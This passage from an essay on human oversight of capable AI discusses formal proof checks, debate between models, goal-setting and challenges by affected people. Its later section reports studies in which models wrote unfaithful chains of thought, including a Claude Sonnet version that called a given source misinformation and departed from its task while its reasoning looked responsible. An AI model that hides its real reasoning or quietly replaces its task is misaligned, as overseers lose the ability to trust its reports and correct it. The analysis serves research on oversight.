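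But people still have to do that work. Earlier in October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had announced a much larger release, with papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, but wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems.

A check also covers only what someone has formalised. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one such counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. The accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many exist. A reader who knows only that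 Lean accepted the proof may think the check covered more than it did.

Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true and still not know what to do with it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to let AI models do those new things too.

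Outside mathematics, engineers can prove some useful properties of software, such as that a refund program never pays out more than £5,000 a day or that a scheduling program always leaves workers 11 hours between shifts. The scheduling program could still give one worker no shifts at all, so somebody has to notice that the theorem doesn't rule this out. No proof can show that a courier delivered four meals or that a valley is empty of civilians, because these depend on facts outside the software. A car whose planning software provably keeps a safe distance from everything its sensors detect may still hit a cyclist they missed.

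### Debate between models

When nobody can state the question as a theorem, people can use debate, in which two models defend different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out, as the physicists recognised the mistakes in their solutions. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

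*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared the effects of debate and a single adviser on human judges. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028), but showed no real change after they heard a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). Judges who were less confident at the start benefited more from debate. When weaker AI models judged, the results ranged from significant improvements to declines.

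This is encouraging, but the effect is smaller than it looks, because the judges in the debate group started ten points below those who heard an adviser and finished only about nine points ahead. They were still wrong more than 40% of the time, which is far too often for deciding on a military strike or a dismissal. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0 and so is no evidence of a real effect.

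Earlier experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In several of them, the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see. According to a summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy in this setting because the debaters bring out evidence from the passage. Gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Some of the comparisons also made consultancy look worse than it is, because the experimenters forced the adviser to defend an answer it would not have endorsed. A fairer comparison lets the adviser argue for what it believes, so that the two methods differ only in whether there is a critic.

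Debate therefore suits disputes that depend on a fact the judge can check. In the courier's case, one model could argue for suspension and another could argue against it by pointing out that all four complaints came from one building with its entrance in a courtyard. The reviewer could confirm that on a map in a minute without understanding the fraud software. Debate would help her much less if the models disagreed about a long statistical argument, or if both had overlooked the courtyard.

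*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses such exchanges mathematically. It allows for human mistakes, whereas some earlier proofs about debate defined the right answer as whatever the human judged it to be. The paper's guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

An invented example shows why the second number matters. Suppose a reviewer makes five independent checks and rejects a claim if it fails any of them. Each check would let a false claim through 30% of the time, and she botches 10% of the checks, which can make a false claim pass or a true one fail. A false claim then survives all five checks at most about 1% of the time (0.4 to the fifth power), but she also rejects about 41% of true claims. She is only 2.4 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one, far below the ratio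 of 49 she would need if both errors were equally bad. If she botched only one check in 1,000, the ratio would be about 200. Adding checks catches more false claims, but it also rejects many true ones unless the checks are so simple that she rarely botches them.

### People set the aims and machines choose the means

People could also decide what a system should achieve and what it must not do, and leave the method to the machine. Overseers would then need to understand their own aims, which they should know better than any machine does. Liu and Xu consider the power to set goals the first part of human control. For example, society, not programmers alone, should decide whether a car puts its passengers or pedestrians first in an unavoidable crash.

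At present, the strengths of people and models fit this division quite well. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents are excellent at calculation but lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When asked to propose new problems, the agents focused on details that a human might find uninteresting. The researchers make no prediction about future models. If models acquire good taste, people will lose their advantage in choosing problems, but they may still have the right to choose.

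Stating an aim exactly is hard. The physicists tried to write 50 precise problems, but two left a convention unspecified, so more than one answer was defensible. If specialists can leave such gaps in a physics problem, a manager who asks software to "reduce staff turnover" will leave far more. The software could do that by hiring only people with few other options, and the manager would see turnover fall but might never learn how. Preset limits can rule out the bad methods people anticipate, but a more capable machine will find methods they did not anticipate.

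Liu and Xu would also let the level of risk determine who decides. AI could act alone on routine work such as data entry and propose decisions under supervision in areas such as content moderation. In surgery or the use of weapons, it would only assist, and a human would always make the final decision. This is sensible as long as people can judge the results. But rejecting a correct diagnosis can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one, so if a system is rarely wrong, a doctor who can overrule it may cause more deaths than she prevents. Choosing who decides therefore requires the ratio in the table as well as the level of risk.

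### Challenge by the people affected

The people affected by a decision often know something that neither the machine nor its overseer does. For example, a courier knows where the entrance to a building is. If nobody has recorded that fact, the machine cannot use it, however well it reasons.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' imagined hiring system shows what such a challenge could correct. The software links applicants' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to traits such as conscientiousness, which it learned to do from interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. An applicant with a partly paralysed face could immediately explain why her expression looks flat, without knowing anything about machine learning. But in the example, applicants never see their scores or learn how the software reached them, so she would have no chance to explain.

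Challenges also help an employer learn the system's limits. If one applicant complains about how the system scored her expression, a recruiter can correct that case, but if 30 applicants make the same complaint, the employer has found a fault that its own tests missed.

People can't challenge harms they don't notice, and someone killed in an air strike can't appeal. More capable machines may also justify their decisions so persuasively that people with a good case give up. Challenges should therefore go to someone who examines the disputed facts and doesn't just judge which side argues better.

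### Can anyone check the tracking condition?

The tracking condition seems to avoid this difficulty, because a system can respond to the relevant human reasons without anyone understanding each decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. A thermometer tracks the temperature even if its owner doesn't know why mercury expands. Similarly, a machine could be much cleverer than its owner and still do what she has reason to want.

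Liu and Xu, by contrast, hold that humans must understand how an AI system makes decisions, because they can't intervene effectively otherwise. This is too strict as a definition of control, since the director of a hospital can be in control of it without being able to follow every decision her surgeons make. But they are right that control is of limited use if no one can check it. If a system tracked its owner's reasons and nobody could tell, the owner would have no better grounds for relying on it than if it didn't track them.

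The tracing condition depends on checking too, because the technical understanding it demands of at least one person is knowledge of limits.

An overseer might try to check by reading the machine's own account of its reasons. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, and they often find that it doesn't. In many experiments, they plant a hint in the question and see whether the model admits to using it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use. In some cases, the written reasoning left out important parts of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the model's action from it.

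*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows how an unfaithful account can look responsible. It tested whether older models would stick to a source they had been given when it conflicted with their training. A version of Claude Sonnet often argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. This pattern made up 65% of its reasoning on such sources, and 97% on safety and social topics. Someone who read the reasoning without the original instruction would see a careful model and not realise that it had replaced its task with another. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the document. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned faithfully in 81% of cases, so the problem varies a lot between models.

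*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews research finding that a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning when a problem needs a lot of computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. A weak model may need to work out part of the problem in writing, while a stronger one can reach the answer without doing so. If so, written reasons are least reliable on tasks that are easy for the machine, including some that are hard for its overseer, who most needs an explanation there.

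Overseers also have little published evidence on how far to trust a particular model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety framework reports do not cover it systematically. Until that changes, a reviewer should treat a model's reasons as suggestions about what to check, and not uphold a dismissal just because they sound good.

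The other way to check is by experiment. An employer can change an applicant's name or nationality, leave everything else alone and see whether the score changes. The employer doesn't need to know how the software works or trust its explanations. An explanation of what would have changed the result, such as two more years' experience, is useful because the employer can test it by rerunning the software with the extra years.

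But the tester still has to think of the right thing to vary. A classifier that separated wolves from huskies seemed to work until someone thought to check whether it was relying on snow in the background. The tester also has to know how the output should change, which is harder when she can't judge the output.

One partial way to check a machine that understands more than its overseers is for them to build tests whose answers they know because they created the facts. An army can place a dummy radar on a test range, for example, or a platform can add invented fraud cases to a queue. The one physics problem that no model solved was a test of this kind. Its author started with an equation, produced a curve from it and asked for an equation that would give that curve, so he knew more than the solver without having to be cleverer. But the problem also depended on a loose reading of its terms,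 so it is not a clean demonstration of the method.

Testers can also look for contradictions. In research cited in *Would this change your answer?*, models sometimes answered "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X. An overseer can see that at least one of these answers must be wrong without knowing X or Y. A consistent model may still be wrong, so such tests can expose a failure of tracking but can't establish that the condition holds.

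Checking the tracking condition therefore requires less understanding than Liu and Xu demand, but more than the condition itself does. Nobody has to understand every decision, but people must be able to say what the right response would have been in a reasonable sample of cases. They also have to assume that the system behaves the same way in cases they cannot judge. That assumption is fairly safe for fraud reviews, because a careful person with enough time can establish the facts of almost any case. It is much less safe for a system that plans a military campaign or runs a company's research, because people may be able to judge only the easy cases, and the serious mistakes may be in the others.
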